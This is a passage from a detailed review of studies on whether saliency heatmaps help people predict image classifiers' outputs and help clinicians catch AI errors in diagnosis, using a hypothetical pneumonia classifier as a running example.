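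The evidence on training is also mixed. Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education were better at noticing missing information, but the effect was small. The difference between the lowest and highest of five education levels was about 0.7 of a question out of four. Knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference, though few participants had much of it. Chromik and colleagues cite research in which even data scientists took visual explanations at face value.

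Feedback may work better than instruction. In the loan study, the online participants lowered their ratings only after seeing their test results, and 69% of them agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. The researchers didn't test them again, so the results may have made them more modest without making them better at reading the display. A hospital could try something similar by asking radiologists to predict the pneumonia classifier's output on altered films before they use its heatmaps.

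More direct evidence supports changing the display. When Schuff and colleagues replaced shaded words with bars, word length no longer affected the ratings. In another version, they adjusted the shades to correct for predictable errors, which made the ratings drift less over the session.

A better display could settle some of the open questions about the pneumonia classifier. Separate colours for positive and negative scores would show whether a patch counted for or against pneumonia, and a common scale would show how much it counted. A second map for effusion would show the radiologist whether the same patch supports both diagnoses. No choice of colours can show whether the network responded to the opacity or the brightness of the film, so that question still needs a direct test.

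## Whether heatmaps help people predict what the AI will do

A person who understands the pneumonia classifier should be able to predict its answer for a film they haven't seen it score. Researchers test this in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output after a change to the input. For example, a radiologist might see a film, its score of 0.91 and its heatmap, and then predict whether the classifier would still report pneumonia if someone swapped the hospital's label. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) apply such tests to language models.

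The test is only informative if people can't pass it without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list several controls. People should make predictions for inputs whose explanations they haven't seen, because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a heatmap always highlighted the top of the X-ray for "pneumonia" and the bottom for "healthy", a reader could pass without knowing anything about the model's reasons. The test should also include equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise a radiologist could predict most outputs of an accurate classifier just by diagnosing the patients. Finally, researchers need to compare the results with those of people who saw the same examples without explanations, because people learn something from the examples alone.

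Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing their predictions, but the loan study by Chromik and colleagues already gave reason to doubt such ratings. Hase and Bansal had 32 students predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews and income records, and rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that students predicted better when they rated explanations higher. For film reviews, one extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest link remains possible.

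### A small gain in prediction

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a forward test with 64 people with a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples and the network's answers, including correct detections, misses and false alarms. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging.

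Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs. The maps did not change how confident people were.

Even 60.7% is a poor result, because a person who always answered that the network would report the animal would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (six correct detections and four false alarms) and missed it in the other four. Participants didn't know this mix, so they couldn't have chosen that rule on purpose, but the comparison shows how little of the network's behaviour they could anticipate.

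Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and only 36.7% of the misses. They expected the network to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on only 42.9%. The study wasn't designed to compare types of error, so these figures are less certain than the overall result. Maps may help little with misses because a map marks evidence for an object, and when the network misses the object, it has usually found little evidence.

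The maps had a much larger effect on which features people named than on how accurately they predicted the network's output. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants what the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones that a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears or legs. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned general properties such as colour or background. Whether people saw maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in these answers and about 6% of the variation in prediction accuracy. The researchers didn't alter the photographs to check whether the network relied on the features people named.

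Knowing one feature a model uses isn't enough to predict its output. A radiologist might correctly conclude from heatmaps that a pneumonia classifier responds to opacities in the lower left lung. To predict its answer for a new film, the radiologist would also have to know how pale an opacity must be, how much a second one adds and whether the brightness of the whole film matters. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may even draw attention away from properties such as brightness.

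### Tasks in which maps help and tasks in which they don't

The benefit also depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six attribution methods in three tasks, with about 240 people in each. Participants saw photographs with a model's answers, and most of them also saw maps. After every five examples, they predicted the answers for seven new photographs without maps. The researchers measured the benefit as a ratio:

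$$\text{utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})}$$

In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM raised the average accuracy of people's predictions from 61.6% to 82.5%, a utility of 1.34. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photographs and had nothing to do with the model. These maps had a utility of 0.95, so Grad-CAM's benefit didn't come simply from having a map to look at.

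The second task used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The best methods reached a utility of 1.13. In the third task, the model often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers.

Colin and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Once people see that the model relies on snow, they can apply that rule to any new photograph. But if the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, they still don't know which ear shape goes with which answer. Consistent with this, the maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, there were only three tasks, so something else about the fox photographs could also be responsible.

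A hospital's label on chest X-rays would be like the snow, as long as it appears on the example films and the reader takes the highlighting seriously. Two diseases that both produce pale patches in the same part of the lung would be more like the foxes.

Heatmaps may also add little when people already know where to look. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people predicted how a program would detect vehicles in driving scenes. They took both kinds of simulation test before and after training that showed them the program's hits, misses and false alarms, either with or without heatmaps. Training made them better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, but those who saw heatmaps improved no more than the others. Neither group got better at predicting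 which vehicles the program would miss.

Eye tracking suggested an explanation, since the places people looked at during the tests mattered about as much to the program's output as the places the maps marked. Radiologists also know where to look for pneumonia, so a heatmap over the lungs may add little to what they would have assumed.

### Describing a model without being able to predict it

Experience with machine learning doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested 43 people with such experience on two tasks. In the first, they chose which of two models was more likely to be right about an image. Both models were meant to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. In the second, participants predicted whether a model's answer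 would change after the researchers blurred part of the image.

SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps and "oracle" maps, which the researchers drew by simple rules to point to the right answer, all failed to improve accuracy significantly in either task. Even people who had oracle maps for the images they were judging got only 75.6% right in the first task and 68.1% in the second, compared with 67.8% and 56.9% for people without maps. This suggests that better attribution methods alone wouldn't be enough, because people also have to work out what the highlighting means.

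The study had only about six people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a useful gain. Results from such small groups are unstable. In the first task, for example, people who saw SmoothGrad's maps only during training got 80.0% right, while those who also had them during the test got 48.9%.

The oracle maps did help people describe the models. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with one of the six who saw no maps. In the blurring task, the real maps may have made people less likely to notice a simple pattern, that an answer of "no bus or train" tended to stay the same after blurring. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with only about one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

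Anderson, Dodge and colleagues found a similar gap with a program that played a strategy game (*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Of their 124 participants, those who saw both heatmaps and bar charts of the program's expected rewards described its strategy significantly better than those who saw neither. Yet at three of the 14 decisions, participants with both explanations predicted the next move worst and those with neither predicted it best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information people had to process. For certification, this means an assessor's convincing written account of how a classifier works is weak evidence that the assessor can predict its answers.

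### Choosing maps by mathematical scores

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so a manufacturer might prefer to choose an attribution method by computed scores such as deletion and insertion. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, examined whether those scores identify the maps people can use best. They analysed results from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from one method. For each of 12 image classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps. They then estimated how accurate the network was on that class and judged which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

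| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating the network's accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside a box around the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

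Grad-CAM users did best, although their lead over the Guided Backpropagation group was significant only for the accuracy estimates. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the display, since only its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph.

Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, so these impressions didn't help identify the better method. Before the main trials, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but they then misjudged more than a third of the photographs.

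The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped. If the network was right on 70% of the photographs, people who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong on 30%, less often than any of the groups.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether participants gave better accuracy estimates for classes whose maps scored better. They did for two of the three methods when maps were scored by deletion, and for two when maps were scored by the share inside the object's box. On several other scores, better maps went with worse estimates. These links rest on 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so they are probably less certain than the reported significance suggests. Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores didn't predict which methods were useful.

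Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The case for using it is weak, because it had the worst insertion score of the three methods and its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

### How much an assessor can claim

The table compares prediction accuracy with and without maps in the studies that had both groups. Where a study tested several methods or ways of presenting them, the table gives the unweighted average and the best result. It leaves out the oracle maps.

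| Task | Without maps | With maps, average | With maps, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the network report a cat or horse? | 55.1% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Husky or wolf? | 61.6% | 72.3% | 82.5% |
| Which family of leaf? | 75.2% | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Red fox or kit fox? | 59.9% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Which model is more likely to be right? | 67.8% | 66.1% | 80.0% |
| Will blurring change the answer? | 56.9% | 62.5% | 65.3% |

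The average effect ranges from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 11. The best results overstate the benefit, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which method would do best. The largest gain came from the task with huskies and wolves, where the model relied on a visible cue that people could turn into a simple rule. In four of the six tasks, people who saw heatmaps still got a third or more of the answers wrong on average.

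An assessor who claims to understand the pneumonia classifier from its heatmaps therefore claims more than most participants in these studies could demonstrate. The participants weren't professional assessors, who might do better with more time and many more examples. A certification body can test this by having the assessor predict the classifier's answers on new films, half of which the classifier got wrong. It can then compare the assessor's accuracy with that of colleagues who saw the same example films and scores without heatmaps.

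The test would need a fair number of films. Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right, but only a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100.

Maps that fail such a test may still help an assessor find a real fault, such as a reliance on the hospital's label, even if the assessor can't predict most of the classifier's answers. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which concerns heatmaps for game-playing programs, recommends turning any such finding into a hypothesis that could prove false and testing it by changing the input. The assessor can then report what happened when the labels were swapped, which is a much narrower and more defensible claim than saying they understand the classifier.

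## Whether heatmaps improve clinicians' diagnoses

A radiologist who can't predict the pneumonia classifier's answers might still diagnose patients better with its heatmap. The heatmap could draw attention to a faint opacity, for example, or give the radiologist a reason to doubt a wrong score. Researchers test this by asking clinicians to diagnose patients with and without heatmaps and then checking the diagnoses.

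### Separating the heatmap's effect from the AI's

AI support can improve diagnosis considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. If a study compares clinicians who have AI and heatmaps with clinicians who have neither, gains of this kind may be wrongly attributed to the heatmaps. To isolate the heatmap's effect, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the AI's answer and a heatmap with clinicians who see only the answer.

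They also need separate results for the cases in which the AI is right and those in which it is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $A_R$ the clinicians' accuracy on those cases and $A_W$ their accuracy on the rest. Their overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,A_R + (1 - p)\,A_W$$

Suppose the pneumonia classifier is right on 90 of 100 films, and a heatmap has the following effect (all numbers invented):

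| What the radiologists see | Accuracy where the AI is right | Accuracy where the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Score and heatmap | 98% | 25% | 90.7% |

The heatmap raises the radiologists' overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, but only because they follow the AI more often. They catch 25% of the AI's errors with the heatmap, down from 40% without it. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but a manufacturer who offers the heatmap as a safeguard against the AI's errors couldn't cite the overall gain as evidence, because radiologists catch fewer of those errors with it. At another hospital, if the classifier were right on fewer than about 83% of the films, the same heatmap would lower the radiologists' overall accuracy.

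Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgement, which can do harm when the answer is wrong. Sánchez finds that the evidence of this harm among clinicians comes from single studies or weak designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. A heatmap could reduce automation bias by exposing bad reasons, or increase it by making a wrong answer look well founded.

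### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The university describes the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians received nine vignettes of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each giving the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

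Of the eight vignettes that matter here, two came without AI and provided a baseline. The other six included an AI model's ratings for the three diseases. Three of these used a reasonably accurate model, and three used a model that the team had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

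Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval, 68.3% to 77.8%). The changes are in percentage points from that baseline.

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 | 75.9% |
| Sound | Heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
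| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

With the sound model, clinicians who saw heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't, but the two intervals mostly overlap, so this could easily be chance. With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). The interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so it isn't statistically significant either.

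The researchers' conclusion that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm is slightly stronger than the interval supports. The heatmaps might have undone more than half of the 11.3-point loss or made it a little worse. They are very unlikely to have undone all of it, since even at the top of the interval, clinicians would still be about four points below their unaided accuracy.

This is a poor result for heatmaps, because the team had chosen biases that the maps could expose. For patients over 80, the maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. But a heatmap can only colour the bones, so the clinician still has to realise that the colour refers to bone density, that low bone density indicates age, and that the pneumonia rating therefore depended heavily on age. Jabbour also said that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means.

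The participants were not radiologists, who might be quicker to notice something odd about a film. Each participant also saw only three biased ratings, and someone who used the same system for months might eventually notice the pattern. A hospital can't count on that, though, because patients would be harmed before anyone noticed.

### When explanations increase agreement with the AI

A second chest X-ray experiment, publicised in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), did include radiologists. In 2022 Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and their colleagues had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, look at eight X-rays each and then see advice on them. Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, but the physicians believed it came from an AI tool.

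Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly mattered. Others saw an example X-ray typical of the suggested diagnosis, which the researchers classify as a global explanation.

| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with an example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes were significantly more accurate than those shown examples. When it was wrong, both groups did badly and the small difference between them wasn't significant, though each physician saw only two such X-rays, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The advice was right for six of the eight X-rays, so overall accuracy comes to about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples, and the whole advantage of the boxes comes from those six.

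Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with a box. The researchers combined speed and agreement to measure "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification. Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. But the physicians didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect on their behaviour.

The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation. The boxes also couldn't be faithful or unfaithful to a model's reasoning, because no model had produced the advice. The results show how physicians respond when a mark appears in a plausible place. The form of an explanation seems to matter for text as well. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press account of a 2026 study, radiologists diagnosed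 best when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with only the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation gave more information than a heatmap does, because it named the features the AI had detected, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, as well as outlining where each one was.

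Clinicians' average balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles) was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant; 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations benefited most from the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

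The explanations made clinicians agree with the AI more often, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1% without them. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The interval for that increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the study doesn't establish that explanations increased over-reliance, but it also gives no sign that they reduced it.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In a smaller study, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even though the researchers had included deliberate misclassifications. An eye-tracking study suggests one reason for such results. Physicians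 didn't look at heatmaps more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, so they may have missed signs in the heatmaps that it was wrong.

### What a heatmap adds before or after the AI's answer

In a study by Jin and colleagues, reported by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. A hospital system might present the information in this order. Accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

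Of the changes that neurosurgeons made because of the explanations, 31% were wrong. Together with the small gain, this suggests that the maps rarely changed anyone's mind. If all 35 neurosurgeons gave each of the 25 scans one of two grades, they made 875 gradings, and a gain of 0.8% is 7 more correct gradings. Since 69% of changes were right and 31% wrong, a net gain of 7 requires only about 18 changes, or 2% of all gradings. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows why such a trial has trouble detecting an effect. A reassuring average can also include several patients for whom the map turned a right grade into a wrong one.

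In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers a heatmap before the AI's answer. Each participant looked at three examinations, drawn at random from 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays, and decided whether each showed an abnormality. They decided again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and once more after seeing the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence. The AI had done well on its own test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

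| Cases | Accuracy before any feedback | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the AI was right, the heatmap had almost no effect on accuracy, but seeing the AI's diagnosis afterwards improved it significantly. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell after both the heatmap and the diagnosis, but neither change was significant. On examinations that contained an abnormality, the heatmap significantly reduced accuracy. The average across students and radiographers fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

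A possible reason is that a heatmap without the AI's answer is ambiguous. A Grad-CAM map of a normal wrist also has a brightest spot, and if the map of a fractured wrist highlights the wrong place, a reader may take this as a sign that the fracture isn't real. The students said the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5% of responses, compared with 14.3% for radiographers.

The study doesn't compare AI alone with AI plus a heatmap, because everyone saw both in the same order. Many participants used a mobile phone, which may explain why their unaided accuracy was so low. The study is still useful evidence about the effect of a heatmap by itself, which here added little or nothing.

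In a breast cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues rate highly, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score, to a marked tumour, to a more detailed marking that also showed confidence. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest display, and found the detailed ones harder to understand.

### Favourable results and the designs behind them

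The best result for explanations comes from chest X-rays. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists checked 50 X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for those with unexplained AI and 83.8% for those with explainable AI, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The difference remained significant when the researchers controlled for experience, computer skills and speed.

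Both groups caught 90.4% of the lesions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions and the accuracy on those without, so the radiologists must have cleared about 68% of the lesion-free X-rays with unexplained AI and 77% with explanations. The benefit was therefore fewer false alarms, which would spare some patients a needless scan. We can't tell from balanced accuracy alone whether the radiologists rejected more wrong advice or only accepted more right advice.

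This result belongs beside those from the other trials that compared AI alone with AI and an explanation:

| Task | AI alone | AI with explanation | Difference in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% | +1.5 | Unlikely, given the overlapping intervals |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | 61.7% | 63.9% | +2.3 | No |
| Grade of brain tumour | 87.7% | 88.5% | +0.8 | No |
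| Melanoma or mole | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 | No |
| Lung lesion | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 | Yes |

All five differences are positive, so it would be wrong to conclude that explanations do nothing. An average gain of a point or two is plausible, but most of these trials were too small to confirm it. However, the breast cancer study found a loss, and a crossover study of 16 orthopaedists found no improvement from coloured maps. A small gain could also come entirely from clinicians agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right, as in the invented example with 100 films.

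The order of the conditions may also account for part of the gain. In the brain tumour and melanoma studies, clinicians always saw the explanation last, when they had more practice. The neurosurgeons were also looking at the same scans again, and might have found something the second time even without a map. Chanda and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence only in the last phase, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the explanation.

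In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report a test accuracy of 99% for the system they developed. They conclude that explanations, combined with feedback from radiologists, significantly improved the outcomes. This conclusion doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the feedback.

Better study designs can deal with these problems fairly easily. Researchers can randomly assign clinicians to see explanations or not, as the Michigan team did. They can also have every clinician read the scans both with and without heatmaps, several weeks apart, with half starting with heatmaps. A control group that reads the scans twice without heatmaps would show how much a second reading helps on its own.

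Collecting enough AI errors is harder. If an AI is right 99% of the time, as Nady and colleagues report for their system, readers see only about one error in every 100 scans. To detect whether heatmaps raise the share of errors that radiologists catch from 40% to 50%, researchers need about 390 readings of wrong AI answers in each group by the usual formula, even if every reading is independent. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 7,800 readings per group, so researchers add extra errors. But clinicians who see many wrong answers may become more suspicious than they would be in a real clinic. The radiographers' trust in AI fell from 3.9 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5 after three examinations, and the students' trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4. A trial with many errors may underestimate automation bias in daily work.

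### Clinicians' ratings and their accuracy

Clinicians often say that explanations help them, even when their diagnoses don't improve. In a review of research up to November 2025, Ud Din and colleagues included 51 studies, 37 of which used attribution methods. They recorded the direction of the result wherever a study explicitly measured an outcome.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
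|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong AI answers | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The figures cover all kinds of explanation, not only heatmaps. Both studies with a positive safety result used designs intended to make clinicians think harder, for example by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis.

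The 68% for diagnostic decisions is too favourable to be read as the share of studies in which explanations improved diagnosis. One of the positive results the review cites is the brain tumour study's rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction, as the review explains elsewhere. Some of the other positive studies may also have compared AI and explanations with no AI at all.

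The review's assessment of study quality is more informative, though its method has weaknesses. The team scored each study on five criteria for its type of design. Four or five criteria met meant a low risk of bias, three a moderate risk and fewer a high risk. They then adjusted the result for size. A study with fewer than ten clinicians always counted as high risk, and one with 10 to 19 as moderate. By this method, only eight studies had a low risk of bias, 13 had a moderate risk and 31 a high risk. (These add up to 52, so the review must have counted one study twice.)

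A small sample makes a result imprecise but doesn't bias it in one direction, so the method mixes two different problems. A low risk of bias also doesn't mean that a study measured diagnosis. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. Another, the largest study in the review, tested 118 people who weren't medical experts. The Michigan trial had 457 clinicians, so it isn't among the review's 51 studies. Ud Din and colleagues' remark that the field lacks randomised controlled trials needs correcting to account for that trial.

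Their main observation is better supported. The studies that only asked for opinions were mostly favourable to heatmaps, but the more rigorous tests of performance mostly found little or no benefit. Seventeen of the 51 studies didn't explicitly measure diagnostic decisions.

Other work also tends to rely on ratings. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM maps in 86.7% of their evaluations.

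The way researchers calculate changes in ratings can also exaggerate them. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' trust by 17.5% and their confidence by 12.3%. But the average trust score rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 and the average confidence score from about 7.5 to 7.8, less than 4% each. The larger figures are presumably averages of the percentage change for each image. Such averages exaggerate increases because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%, but a fall from 2 to 1 counts as only −50%.

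Clinicians in the melanoma study also trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. Their average trust score was 7.55 when the AI's diagnosis matched their own and 4.8 when it didn't. This is reasonable for a clinician who is confident in the diagnosis, but it means that trust is lowest when the AI might be correcting a mistake. Showing the AI's uncertainty made no difference to trust.

Clinicians' ratings can evidently understate the benefit of an explanation as well as overstate it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants had less trust in an AI that showed how much each feature contributed to its answer than in an established clinical score. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes, accuracy differed by 7.5 points when the advice was right, but ratings of usefulness didn't differ significantly. In another study, 27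 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output, much as participants in the loan study had.

If most radiologists in a survey called the pneumonia classifier's heatmap helpful, a hospital could infer that radiologists are likely to accept it. The survey would be poor evidence that the heatmap makes diagnosis safer. To support that claim, the manufacturer would need to compare radiologists' diagnoses using the classifier's score with and without the heatmap, including enough films on which the score was wrong.

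### Heatmaps in working hospitals

Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians had time to look at an explanation and knew they were being studied. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies with real or nearly real patients in a clinical workflow, and two of them had opposite results.

In one study, an emergency department gave 45 physicians AI predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. They may have judged that tests and examinations had already given them enough information. In another, clinicians at three centres used explainable AI to help them grade narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound video, and their diagnoses improved significantly. Neither study isolates the effect of the heatmaps, because the clinicians also received predictions.

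None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time or measured what happened to their patients. A certified system would probably stay in use for years, and a radiologist who has seen a thousand heatmaps might have learned which ones to distrust, or might have stopped looking at them. An experiment with eight X-rays can't show which of these would happen.

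## When an explanation helps a person catch the AI's errors

A radiologist who doubts the pneumonia classifier's score of 0.91 can read the film from scratch, but then the AI has saved no work. An explanation might offer a quicker way to check the score. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. On this view, learning how the AI reached its answer doesn't improve the decision unless it helps with that check. The paper also argues that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the small and mixed effects in the clinical trials.

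In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people who follow an AI's wrong advice may have decided, more or less deliberately, that checking it isn't worth the effort. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard enough to make people want the help. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers. Some participants gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

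In one of their tasks, participants solved mazes with a simulated AI and simulated explanations. Mazes suit the theory well because checking whether a marked route runs into a wall is much quicker than finding a route. Few medical decisions are so much quicker to check than to make.

### A scratch and a shadow

Suppose an AI in a factory reports a scratch on a metal casing, and a heatmap marks the spot. An inspector can check the report in a few seconds by looking there. The heatmap doesn't even have to show accurately what the network responded to, because a scratch the inspector can see confirms the report either way.

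The heatmap marks a pale, diffuse shadow on the chest film. The radiologist can see the shadow but still has to decide whether it is pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed part of the lung. That means making the diagnosis again, so the map saves only the time it takes to find the shadow.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and $r$ the cost of redoing the task. Checking with the explanation costs $v$ and reveals a share $d$ of the AI's errors. Assume that redoing the task always gives the right answer and that the check never rejects a correct one. Someone who checks first and redoes the task only if the check fails has an expected cost of

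$$v + p\,d\,r + p\,(1 - d)\,L$$

The table uses invented values, with all costs in seconds of work: $p = 0.1$, $L = 1000$ and $r = 60$.

| What the person does | $v$ | $d$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI without checking | – | – | 100 |
| Redoes the task | – | – | 60 |
| Looks for the marked scratch | 5 | 0.95 | 15.7 |
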